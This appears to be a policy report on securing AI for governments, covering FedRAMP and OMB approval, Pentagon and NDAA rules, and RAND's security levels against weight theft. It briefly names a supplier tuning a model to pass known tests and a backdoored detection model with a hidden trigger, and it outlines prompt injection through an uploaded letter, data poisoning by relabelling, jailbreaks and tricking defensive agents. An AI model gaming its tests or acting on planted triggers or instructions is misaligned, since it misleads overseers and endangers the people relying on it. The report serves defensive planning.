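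Researchers reply that secrecy also weakens security, because fewer people can look for flaws. The June export order gave them an example. It cut off defenders, including the US National Security Agency, when Chinese open-weight models were beginning to show similar abilities. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Nextgov that the order restricted only organisations that "desperately need to test their systems and code". Jenkins overstates his case, since the order also blocked any attacker who relied on the two models it covered.

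Openness about flaws can help attackers too. Musser and colleagues explain that repairing an AI model may require expensive retraining or may be impossible, so developers may leave a system online with a known weakness. Publishing a working attack on such a system the day the attack is discovered would be reckless. A researcher can instead tell the developer privately, allow time for a filter or other partial defence, and then publish enough for others to check the finding.

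### Legal protection for people who test AI

A researcher who attacks a model to find its flaws may do the same things as a criminal. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the main anti-hacking law for good-faith security research, meaning tests that aim to find or fix a flaw and are designed to avoid harm. Two months later, participants in the workshop that Musser and colleagues summarised saw no need to amend anti-hacking laws for AI.

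The policy guides federal prosecutors, but it does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. Researchers who test an open-weight model on their own machines avoid most of these risks because they don't access anyone else's computer. Those who study hosted models depend on the provider's permission, and the provider has the most reason to prevent the findings most likely to embarrass it.

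It is also unclear what counts as a security flaw in an AI system. Musser and colleagues give the example of a person whose sunglasses confuse a facial recognition system. The person could be attacking the system or just wearing sunglasses because of the sun. A researcher who gets a chatbot to give racist answers has found a fault, but perhaps not the kind of security flaw the Justice Department had in mind. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend that researchers who test AI models for bias and other harmful output be exempt from the ban on breaking digital locks.

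An executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, written for university technology staff, notes that the order creates no new regulatory duties for higher education. Researchers who let an AI agent probe other people's systems should still get written permission first, because the agent may go further than they intended.

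Even researchers with full legal protection may hesitate to report a flaw if the government might respond by restricting the model they study. The Commerce Department's concern about Fable 5 was tied to the Amazon report, and its order cut off all users' access for more than two weeks. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is and when it requires new safeguards.

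## What civilian government agencies ask for

Civilian agencies want strong protection for personal data, including protection from their own suppliers, because people who need their services have little choice about providing it. An applicant for unemployment benefit, for example, has only one office to go to and must give it proof of income, and perhaps medical records, to receive the money. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs personnel policy for the federal government, disclosed that intruders had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. Jamison (2026) reported in *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* that more than 70% of OPM's staff now use language models.

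Agencies also have to account for their decisions. A court may ask what a caseworker knew when refusing a claim, and a legislature may ask why refusals have risen. If a chatbot summarised the file, the agency may need the prompt and the answer years later. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explains how to decide which inputs, outputs and audit trails are federal records. An agency may therefore want to keep a full record itself while its provider keeps as little as possible.

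Agencies also need their services to keep running, so they try not to depend on one supplier. The government itself can cut off a supplier. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that in early 2026 all federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company's dispute with the Pentagon. An office whose only claims tool ran on Claude would have had to replace it or return to manual work, even if nothing was wrong with the tool.

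### How an agency approves a system

US law makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its information. An official must authorise a system before the agency uses it, and the official's decision comes near the end of a process that NIST designed:

1. **Rate the harm.** The agency considers what would happen if the system lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. It rates each loss low (limited harm), moderate (serious harm) or high (severe or catastrophic harm). The highest of these ratings becomes the rating of the whole system.
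2. **Take the matching baseline.** NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, has a baseline for each rating. Counting optional enhancements that a baseline makes compulsory, the low baseline has 149 controls, the moderate one 287 and the high one 370.
3. **Adjust it.** The agency drops controls that do not apply, adds others for unusual risks and records its reasons. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the new name of its AI overlay project, should eventually help with this step.
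4. **Assess it.** Assessors read documents, interview staff and test the controls, then list the weaknesses.
5. **Authorise it.** A senior official reads the findings and either accepts the remaining risk by signing or refuses.
6. **Monitor it.** The agency looks for new flaws and changes, and the official can withdraw the authorisation.

Adjusting the controls matters because a single overall rating can be crude. A public flood-warning service holds no secret information, but people may die if it fails, so its high rating for availability gives it the high baseline. The agency can then relax controls that only protect secrets. These rules cover civilian systems, while the Pentagon adds its own scale of impact levels for cloud services.

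### A benefits office adopts a chatbot

Suppose a benefits office wants a chatbot that reads case files and answers caseworkers' questions, such as whether a claimant has sent proof of rent. The office rates confidentiality as moderate because a leak of income and health details could do serious harm. It rates integrity as moderate too, since a false summary could delay money a family needs for food. It rates availability as low because caseworkers can still read the files themselves. The overall rating is moderate, so the office starts from the baseline of 287 controls.

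If the files contain the addresses of people hiding from violent partners, a leak could get someone killed. The office would have to either rate confidentiality as high and start with 83 more controls, or block the chatbot's access to those files. Availability would also need a higher rating if the office later cut its staff and could no longer process claims by hand.

Five controls from the moderate baseline would affect the chatbot directly:

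| Control | What the office does | Harm it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege (AC-6) | The chatbot can open only files that the caseworker may open, and cannot change payments | A curious employee or a manipulated chatbot reading the whole archive |
| Information flow enforcement (AC-4) | The chatbot's server cannot send email or contact outside websites | Hidden instructions in an uploaded letter sending case data to a stranger |
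| Event logging (AU-2) | The system records each question, the files used and the answer | Misuse that nobody can trace, and decisions that nobody can explain |
| Configuration change control (CM-3) | Staff try each new model version on sample files before it handles claims | An update that makes the summaries worse |
| Contingency plan (CP-2) | Caseworkers practise working without the chatbot | An outage that delays payments |

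The contingency plan should not consist only of a second chatbot, because rival services can fail together, as they did on 3 September 2026.

### Reusing a cloud approval through FedRAMP

A popular cloud service may have dozens of agencies as customers. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) saves each of them from having to examine the same data centres. An independent assessor checks the service, and other agencies reuse the evidence. Each agency must still authorise its own system, because FedRAMP can establish that a supplier encrypts stored files but not that the benefits office has given the right caseworkers access to them.

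Reusing a security assessment saves money only when enough agencies use the service. In a hypothetical example, 24 agencies that each spend $400,000 to assess a service separately would spend $9.6 million in total. If they share an assessment that costs $1 million and each spends another $50,000 on its own checks, the total falls to $2.2 million. But with only one customer, the shared assessment and the agency's checks cost $1.05 million, more than twice as much as a separate assessment. A small supplier may therefore stay out of the market, which leaves agencies more dependent on large suppliers.

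Under FedRAMP's older route, called Rev5, a supplier usually needed an agency sponsor, so it had to find a government customer before it had the approval that customers wanted. In 2025 FedRAMP began testing a replacement, 20x, which needs no sponsor and relies more on measurements that software can check. That August the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP and negotiates contracts for the whole government, gave priority to chatbots and similar services for everyday use by federal workers. To qualify, a service needed demand from agencies and had to be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months (GSA, 2025). FedRAMP put ChatGPT on the priority list in September.

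FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) opened the faster 20x process to all cloud providers in June 2026 and set June 2027 as the end of new Rev5 applications. FedRAMP had already renamed its approvals "certifications", which makes them harder to confuse with an agency's authorisation, and replaced its low, moderate and high levels with classes A to D. The 20x route for Class D, the most demanding, was still being piloted in autumn 2026, so agencies with highly sensitive files could not yet count on it.

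Certified suppliers must also send quarterly reports and announce significant changes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Change notices are especially useful for AI services because a provider may replace its model several times a year without changing its data centre or login page.

### Approving the use as well as the system

None of the five controls in the benefits office would stop the chatbot from overlooking a document. Federal rules deal with this risk separately. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda, one on using AI and one on buying it. Neither applies to AI that is part of a national security system.

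OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. Before using such AI, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team must review. The agency must then monitor the results, train the staff who use the AI, keep suitable human oversight and offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate.

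An official must also sign to accept the risk of the particular use. This doesn't replace the system's authorisation, so the benefits office may need two signatures. One, a security requirement, is to accept the remaining risk of intrusion or failure, and the other, a control requirement, is to accept the risk of letting a chatbot influence people's benefits.

A short demonstration by the supplier is not enough, because a small test can miss errors that affect many people. If the chatbot overlooks an important document in 1% of files, then at 20,000 claims a month, 200 people's claims may go wrong each month even if nobody attacks the system. A trial on 50 files would have about a 60% chance of finding no errors, while a trial on 500 files would have less than a 1% chance.

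Agencies can sometimes avoid the requirements. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. That officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work, but must report the waiver to OMB and normally publish a summary. Agencies may also interpret the definition of high-impact AI to exclude some tools. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, reported that OPM thinks tools that help evaluate job applicants probably fall outside the definition.

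The benefits office could make a similar argument, since a caseworker makes the final decision. OMB says AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so the argument should depend on what caseworkers do in practice. The office has a good case if they open the file and use the summary only to find the right page. But if they have four minutes per claim and read only the summary, the chatbot is a principal basis for the decision, regardless of what the office's manual requires.

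### What agencies put in the contract

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) requires AI contracts to permanently prohibit suppliers from using non-public agency data, including the model's answers, to train commercial AI without the agency's explicit consent. Agencies must be able to test the product regularly on data that the supplier should not see, because a supplier that knows the test questions could tune the model to pass. OMB also encourages agencies to require suppliers to return to an earlier version if a new one performs worse.

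OMB requires terms that limit lock-in by keeping the cost of switching suppliers down, such as portable data and models, help with the handover and clear prices. Recent discounts show why agencies need these terms. Anthropic offered Claude to agencies for $1 per user until 31 October 2026 (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). The next deal charges by use, at a 40% discount with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). OpenAI had also replaced its flat fee with charges for use.

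For example, an office with 1,000 users would have paid $1,000 for the introductory offer. If each user then consumed $20 of service a month at list price, the office would pay $144,000 a year after the discount. That might still be good value. The lack of a minimum purchase makes leaving easier, but by then the staff would know the product and the office would have built its prompts and tests around it.

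GSA has since written standard terms for products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. They took effect on 19 October 2026 and override conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) adds that the government can suspend use of a model at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that makes the model noticeably more biased, less accurate or less restrained by safeguards. Seven days may be too long for a benefits office, since a worse model could process thousands of claims before the notice arrives. The office should ask for a fixed version of the model or for notice before the change, as OMB suggests for new features.

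PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the draft's obligations for developers of open-weight models unworkable. The objection was reasonable, because these developers never see the government's data. In the final version, GSA required contractors to pass duties on only to subcontractors that handle such data. Its rules on foreign control are still stricter for open-weight models than for fully open ones, whose training code and data are also public. Public training data gives an agency more to inspect, though few agencies could search all of it for planted examples.

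### Which demands Britain shares

British agencies make many of the same demands under different laws. When software alone makes a significant decision about someone, UK data protection law lets that person contest it and ask for a human to intervene. Central government departments must publish records of certain algorithmic tools that influence decisions about the public. The British government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) warn buyers about lock-in. Agencies in both countries probably make these demands because citizens have to deal with the state and can challenge its decisions.

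Britain has no direct equivalent of FedRAMP, the American approval process. Its National Cyber Security Centre publishes 14 principles for cloud security, and each department judges whether a service is good enough for its purpose. For critical systems, departments use GovAssure, which checks whether they achieve certain outcomes, whereas FedRAMP starts from one of three fixed lists of controls.

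Current US policy adds two demands. OMB tells agencies to favour AI developed in the United States, and a later memorandum requires the language models they buy to be "truth-seeking" and free of ideological manipulation, according to Government Executive's *White House instructs agencies to stop using ‘biased’ AI* (2025). Every benefits office needs accurate answers, but it is much harder to test whether an answer is ideological than whether it is accurate. GSA's final terms mostly replaced "unbiased AI principles" with a duty to make reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity.

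### Is approval slow paperwork?

Suppliers have long complained that federal approval takes too much time and money. Before FedRAMP redesigned its central review in 2016, an approval could take 12 to 18 months. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported that agencies' and suppliers' cost estimates ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars. Such delays are worse for AI than for most software. After 18 months, the developer may already have replaced the model, and staff may have pasted case files into an unapproved chatbot while they waited.

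The reforms seem to have reduced the wait. FedRAMP opened applications for Class C on 31 August 2026 and announced the first full 20x certification in that class on 2 November, so the review took about nine weeks at most. That figure comes from one case and excludes the supplier's preparation, which may take much longer.

Critics also argue that assessors reward good documents more than good security. In 2023 intruders linked to China read email at the US State and Commerce departments through Microsoft's cloud service, which had FedRAMP approval. The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable. It blamed a series of failures at Microsoft, which had occurred despite years of approvals and reports.

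Defenders of the approval process can cite the same case. The State Department discovered the intrusion because it kept detailed logs of mailbox access and had written an alert for unusual activity. The approval process requires logging and monitoring, although the department had paid extra for logs that many other customers lacked. British evidence also supports outside assessment. Government departments there previously assessed themselves. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) reports that independent reviewers found significant gaps when they examined 58 critical government systems under GovAssure.

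Defenders of independent assessment have the better case for keeping it, but critics are right that it should test more of what suppliers actually do. FedRAMP has begun to do this. It now runs quarterly tests of the inboxes that suppliers must keep for urgent security messages, and its public listings show which suppliers are under a corrective action plan. In July 2026, however, it stopped publishing figures on how often agencies reuse its approvals, so it is harder for outsiders to check how much duplicate work the programme saves.

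## What armed forces and intelligence agencies ask for

Armed forces do plenty of office work, and for that their security requirements are roughly the same as a benefits office's. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) mentions the Pentagon's plan to give a chatbot tool called GenAI.mil to millions of troops, civilian staff and contractors. The requirements are much stricter when a model helps to plan operations, choose targets or defend military networks.

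The likely attacker is a foreign state. Unlike a criminal, who can move on to another target, a state that wants a particular country's war plans has to get them from that country, and it can keep trying for years. It can also use methods that few criminals have the resources for, such as recruiting a technician or tampering with a shipment of servers.

Military systems also have to work when their users are cut off. Enemies jam radio links, cut cables and attack data centres, as Iran did in March 2026. Forces in the field therefore want a copy of the model on their own hardware, since they may be unable to reach a hosted one, but keeping that copy up to date is hard. A model with 70 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 140 gigabytes. A ship with a satellite link of one megabit per second would need about 13 days to download a new version. The crew would probably wait until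 the next port to update, and use the model with any known flaws until then.

Mistakes in military use can kill people, and a strike on the wrong building can't be reversed the way a wrongly refused benefit can be on appeal. Vincent cites research in which models acting as military decision-makers tended to escalate quickly under time pressure. Models can fail this way without any intruder, so military buyers have to test a model's judgement as well as its defences.

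Commanders also want to be sure a supplier cannot interrupt an operation. A provider might switch off a hosted model because of a contract dispute, such as the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use, or because a government orders it to. The Commerce Department's export order of June 2026 cut off even the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects US military networks. A force that runs a copy on its own machines can keep using the model, although it still depends on the developer for repairs and new versions.

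### How military rules build on civilian ones

US law has a separate category for national security systems, which covers intelligence, military command and weapons systems, as well as any system that handles classified information. It excludes payroll and other routine business systems unless they handle classified information. National security systems use security controls from the same NIST catalogue as civilian agencies, but a separate government committee sets the rules for selecting them. The Pentagon follows those rules for all its systems, including payroll.

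The committee usefully keeps each system's ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability separate, while the civilian method gives each system one overall rating. An air-raid siren network could therefore start with strict controls for availability and light ones for confidentiality, whereas the civilian flood-warning service had to start with the full high baseline.

The Pentagon uses impact levels for cloud services, based mainly on how sensitive the information is. It has merged levels 1 and 3 into the others.

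| Impact level | Information | What the cloud provider needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or other low-risk information | FedRAMP approval, which the Pentagon accepts as equivalent |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | FedRAMP approval and extra Pentagon controls |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including unclassified national security systems | Further controls and strict separation from customers outside the federal government |
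| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | A closed system on a classified network, run by staff with clearances |

A company that already sells to civilian agencies can reuse much of its evidence at levels 2 and 4. Level 6 takes much more work, because the company has to run a separate copy of its service with separate staff. In May 2026 eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to Vincent.

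The most sensitive work often happens on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks. A thief cannot reach the weights there over the internet, and a manipulated agent cannot email files to an outsider. But people still carry things in and out, and in 2008 an infected USB drive spread malware to classified US military networks. An air gap also prevents the developer from monitoring for misuse and slows updates, since staff must check each one and carry it across.

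Anyone who handles classified information needs a security clearance, which the government grants after investigating the person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. The files from these investigations are valuable to spies, and intruders stole millions of them from the US Office of Personnel Management in 2015. The clearance requirement also limits who can repair a model. Foreign citizens usually cannot get a clearance, so if the engineer who best understands a fault is one, a cleared colleague has to describe the fault to her without revealing the data that caused it.

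### The Pentagon's guide to securing AI

The Pentagon explains how to adapt these rules in its *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025). The guide applies to any AI system that the Pentagon operates or that a contractor operates for it. It divides a system into the model and the "infrastructure layer", meaning the computers, networks and software that host the model.

Only the infrastructure layer needs its own authorisation. The model goes through a lighter assessment, and the results go into the file that the authorising official reads. A unit that adds a model to an approved system therefore usually needs no new authorisation, although the official can demand one. This saves time, but the official's decision is difficult because two models may run on identical servers and pass the same software scans, yet one may be much easier to manipulate.

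| Stage | What the Pentagon asks for |
|---|---|
| Design and purchase | Records of where data and models came from, suppliers that meet the same standards as the military user, and an intelligence assessment of whether the system gives troops a technical advantage that needs extra protection |
| Development | An authorised training environment, checks for altered data and code, and new tests of the model after each security fix |
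| Deployment | Evidence about the model's source, training and test results, and rules set in advance for when to retrain it |
| Monitoring | Alerts for unexpected behaviour and hostile inputs, and a review of the controls at least once a year |
| Disposal | Destruction of the weights, data, test results and related software |

The disposal rule matters because a model may have memorised secrets, so a forgotten copy of its weights can be as sensitive as the documents it learned from. Customers cannot shred the disks in the cloud, so staff destroy the encryption keys instead, which makes the data left on the disks unreadable.

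The guide has tables of threats and security controls for every stage except disposal, but teams must work out for themselves which controls address which threats. One threat at the development stage is model poisoning. For example, if a contractor is training a model to find tanks in satellite photographs, an enemy agent on the staff could relabel every tank with a certain paint mark as a truck. The recommended controls include dual authorisation, which requires two people to approve a change, so the agent would need an accomplice. Integrity checks could also reveal that someone had altered the files. Neither control would help if the labels were already wrong when the contractor bought the photographs. In that case, the contractor would need the provenance records that the Pentagon asks for at the purchase stage.

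Deployment threats include "chaff data", junk that an enemy sends to confuse a system, and "cost harvesting", which makes the system waste computing power. If a model sorts radio reports, an enemy might flood it with thousands of false ones. Recommended controls include spare capacity and monitoring for such floods. A filter that simply blocked repetitive reports would be dangerous, because a unit under heavy attack may also send the same message repeatedly.

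The deployment tables also cover attackers who work out what was in a model's training data. On a network, filtering the output and watching for unusual account activity make this harder. These measures do little if the enemy captures a vehicle with the model on board, since the enemy can then copy the weights and test them without any filter. The demand for offline operation therefore conflicts with the demand for secrecy. A force can reduce the conflict by excluding its most secret data when it trains models for use at the front.

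Much of the guide is advice, so military organisations choose which of its controls are suitable and feasible, and each sets its own tolerance for risk. Authorising officials may accept an AI system without monitoring if they document the reasons. This flexibility makes sense for an organisation whose systems range from payroll software to submarines, but it means two commands could protect the same model very differently.

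### What Congress requires

Congress asked for firmer rules in the defence authorisation law for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), it gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must address seven named threats:

- tampering with models;
- leaks of data;
- prompt injection;
- model extraction, which includes copying a model through its answers;
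- jailbreaks;
- attacks through suppliers;
- serialization attacks, in which someone hides a program in the file that stores a model, so that it runs when a user loads the model.

The list is more up to date than the guide's threat tables, which cover injection attacks only in general terms and omit jailbreaks. It also mixes security and control requirements by listing jailbreaks alongside tampering and leaks.

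*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) will require companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon to follow a new security framework. The framework covers AI systems the Pentagon acquires and everything used to build them: source code, model weights, training methods, training data and the software that tests whether the system is trustworthy. Congress was right to include more than the weights, because a thief could use the methods and data to train a similar model, or use the tests to train a bad model to pass them.

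Protection must be proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering could do. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that for national security systems. This could affect much of a company's commercial business. If a developer sells the same model to the Pentagon and to retailers, the weights are identical, so a spy will target the less protected copy. A developer can keep military prompts on a separate network, but it cannot keep the weights secret from a foreign state unless it protects every copy. The law does not make clear whether the strictest requirements would apply to the retail copies. A version that the developer has retrained on military data is easier to protect separately.

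Congress told the Pentagon to write the requirements into its procurement rules and to build the framework on existing schemes, including the Pentagon's certification programme for contractors. The Pentagon suspended the next phase of that programme in July 2026. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework and that the certification programme took years to go from law to working scheme.

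The Pentagon must also weigh the benefits of each security requirement against "the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI, and its method for comparing them should be transparent where feasible. Google DeepMind makes a similar trade-off in its safety framework but publishes no figures. If the Pentagon published its analysis, outsiders could check it.

The Pentagon owed Congress a progress update on section 1513 by 16 June 2026 and a review of its AI security practices under section 1512 by 31 August. The review had to cover staff's use of unauthorised AI, including models from foreign countries of concern. About three weeks before the August deadline, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* still described the review as due. Neither document seems to have become public by early December, but the Pentagon may have met both deadlines, because the law requires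 it to send the documents to congressional committees, not to publish them.

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. According to Vincent, these companies would have to disclose who can access their model weights and report serious incidents, such as theft of the weights, within 72 hours. They would have seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model, and would have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate. GSA's contract terms for civilian agencies also set deadlines of 72 hours and seven days, so one reporting system could perhaps serve both military and civilian customers.

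### When the question is the secret

Intelligence agencies have an extra reason to keep prompts private. An analyst who asks a model about one harbour on one date reveals what the agency is watching, even if the answer contains only public facts. Deleting the records quickly is not enough, because the provider's staff might see the prompt when it arrives.

Combining harmless facts can also create a secret. A fuel order, a leave schedule and a repair record may each be unclassified, but together they could show when a squadron will be ready to fly. The Pentagon warns about this in its guide, and language models make the problem worse because they are good at combining information from scattered documents. An agency may therefore have to treat a model as classified even if it trained the model only on unclassified files.

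For intelligence work at the highest levels of secrecy, the guide refers readers to existing policies, many of which are not public. The defence law adds some tasks that are public. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), a preliminary reading by an AI safety organisation, explains that the NSA must look for weaknesses in advanced AI that foreign states could use for theft or sabotage. The intelligence agencies' chief AI officer must set standards for testing models in proportion to their risk. Commercial developers could benefit from the NSA's work, because the agency knows more than any company about how state attackers operate. Anthropic has said that robust protection against states will need help from national security agencies.

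### Protection against speed

Military leaders also want new AI quickly. On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued three memoranda that together set what Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) calls a "wartime-speed" agenda. One of them, the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), aims at "military AI dominance". *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology to the government, says the strategy's aims include removing policies, approval chains and governance requirements that slow adoption. It also describes seven leading projects, each with one accountable leader and an aggressive timetable.

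Armed forces have a stronger case for speed than companies do, because an army that waits three months for a better model may lose soldiers rather than sales. In a hypothetical example, a base faces 40 enemy drones a month. Its current detection model misses 10% of them and a new one would miss 5%, but a security review would take three months. Waiting would let six more drones through. Skipping the review is also risky, because the new model may contain a hidden trigger that would let an enemy fly 100 drones past it in one attack, 95 more than it would otherwise miss. A review that was certain to find the trigger would be worth the wait only if the chance of such an attack were above about 6%. If the review had a 50% chance of finding it, the threshold would be about 13%.

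Nobody can estimate that chance well, so both the impatient and the cautious can choose numbers that suit them. It would be better for the base to start using the new model immediately and keep the old one running beside it. The old model would still catch about 90 of the 100 drones in a triggered attack. Running both requires extra hardware and produces more false alarms. Quick adoption is much easier to justify with an independent fallback like this than when the new model replaces everything that came before it.

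The Pentagon has tried to combine speed and protection in its rules for AI-written software, which took effect on 8 September 2026. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the rules encourage the use of AI but treat the code it writes as "unverified input". This code must pass the same kinds of review and security tests as human-written code, and a person must approve any change to a security-critical or safety-critical function. Teams must record which models and versions they used, and they may not enter non-public code into outside AI tools that the Pentagon has not approved.

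Requiring human approval only for critical changes could save reviewers a lot of time. If AI agents write 20,000 lines of code a week and a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, reading everything takes 100 hours. If a tenth of the code is critical, reading only that part takes 10 hours. The saving depends on correctly identifying which changes are critical, and an attacker would try to hide a dangerous change in a file that looks unimportant.

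If a person must approve each step an AI agent takes to defend a network, the response may be too slow to stop an attack. Through Project Griffin, the US Army aims to build agents that read data from its network sensors and carry out defensive actions automatically. An Army official quoted in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026) worried that the agents could themselves become targets: "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed." An enemy could, for example, trick an agent into disconnecting a healthy computer within a second. The Army could let agents take steps that are easy to reverse, such as isolating one laptop, and require a person's approval before they shut down a command network.

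Congress also wants both speed and protection. The Institute for Law & AI counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 law, many of which promote adoption while others require standards. In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying new models rapidly, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. These aims can support each other. If the Pentagon learns quickly about failures in use, it can shorten its checks before deployment, at least for systems whose first failure is unlikely to kill anyone.

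### How NATO's position differs

NATO, the military alliance of 32 countries, makes many of the same demands. In 2021 it adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, one of which requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO also wants to acquire systems quickly. In 2025 it bought a version of Maven, an AI system for military planning and intelligence made by the American company Palantir, about six months after setting out what it needed.

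The alliance faces a supply risk that the Pentagon does not. Most leading Western models come from American companies, so the US government can interrupt the supply to every other member. The text of the June 2026 export order made no general exception for allies. Members also keep secrets from one another and each vets its own staff, so a shared model must not reveal one country's intelligence to another country's officers.

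Air-gapped systems reduce dependence on a foreign supplier but do not remove it. In November 2025 NATO's technology agency agreed to buy an air-gapped version of Google's cloud for a training and analysis centre in Poland. NATO can keep its data there without a connection to Google, and a broken link to the United States should not stop the service. But the centre will still need updates from Google, and the US government could block them.

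## How strong an attacker to plan for

Strong protection costs money and slows work, so every user of AI has to decide which attackers to defend against. The choice is hardest for commercial developers, because both criminals and states may want their model weights.

### RAND's five classes of attack

RAND (2024) sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and described a security level to match each class. Google DeepMind and Anthropic now refer to this scale in their safety frameworks. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same classes and extends the scale from model weights to research know-how.

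| Level | Attacks it should stop | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Organised crime, industrial espionage and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but good access | Several months | $1 million |
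| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 specialists with state support | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

The classes describe operations rather than attackers. The same state may spend $1 billion on one target and send a cheap phishing email to another. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-class operations a year, but they reserve SL5-class operations for a handful of targets.

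To build the scale, the researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from guessed passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and looked for real cases of each. The experts then helped to score, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each method was for each class of attacker against an average technology company with basic security. The researchers generally assigned each protective measure to the lowest level at which the method it blocks scored above 1. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for states, so a company needs defences against them only from SL4 upwards.

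These scores are informed opinion. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar split over soundproof rooms and shielding against stray radio signals. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether these were worth the cost, while experts from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential. The two groups have probably seen different attacks, and much of what the intelligence experts have seen is secret.

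A system that meets its security level can still be breached. RAND defines SL4 as security that can "likely thwart most" standard state operations, and it words SL5 even more cautiously. If a system stops 98% of such operations and states try 20 times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 33%.

AI is also changing what each budget can buy. The table counts people because, in 2024, attackers needed people for most of the work. If AI agents can do the work of nine people in a team of ten, one criminal with a modest budget can mount an attack that used to take the whole team. Developers should therefore read the table as a measure of the amount of skilled work an attack takes, whether people or machines do it.

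### How close developers are to SL5

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could already use proven technology to build an SL5 data centre for running trained models. For this kind of facility, that conclusion replaces RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible". The design relies on strict separation between parts of the system and on data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Its users would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

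Actual protection at AI companies is much weaker. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that works with developers and security specialists, says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice falls short of SL5. It expects this still to be true when AI can automate AI research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most frontier developers may already have many of the measures for the lower levels and could probably start on SL3 now. These are estimates rather than audits, so they cannot show that any particular company has reached SL3.

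### What the SL5 draft asks for

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding they need it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), its first draft standard, was published in March and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips. Contributors include security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

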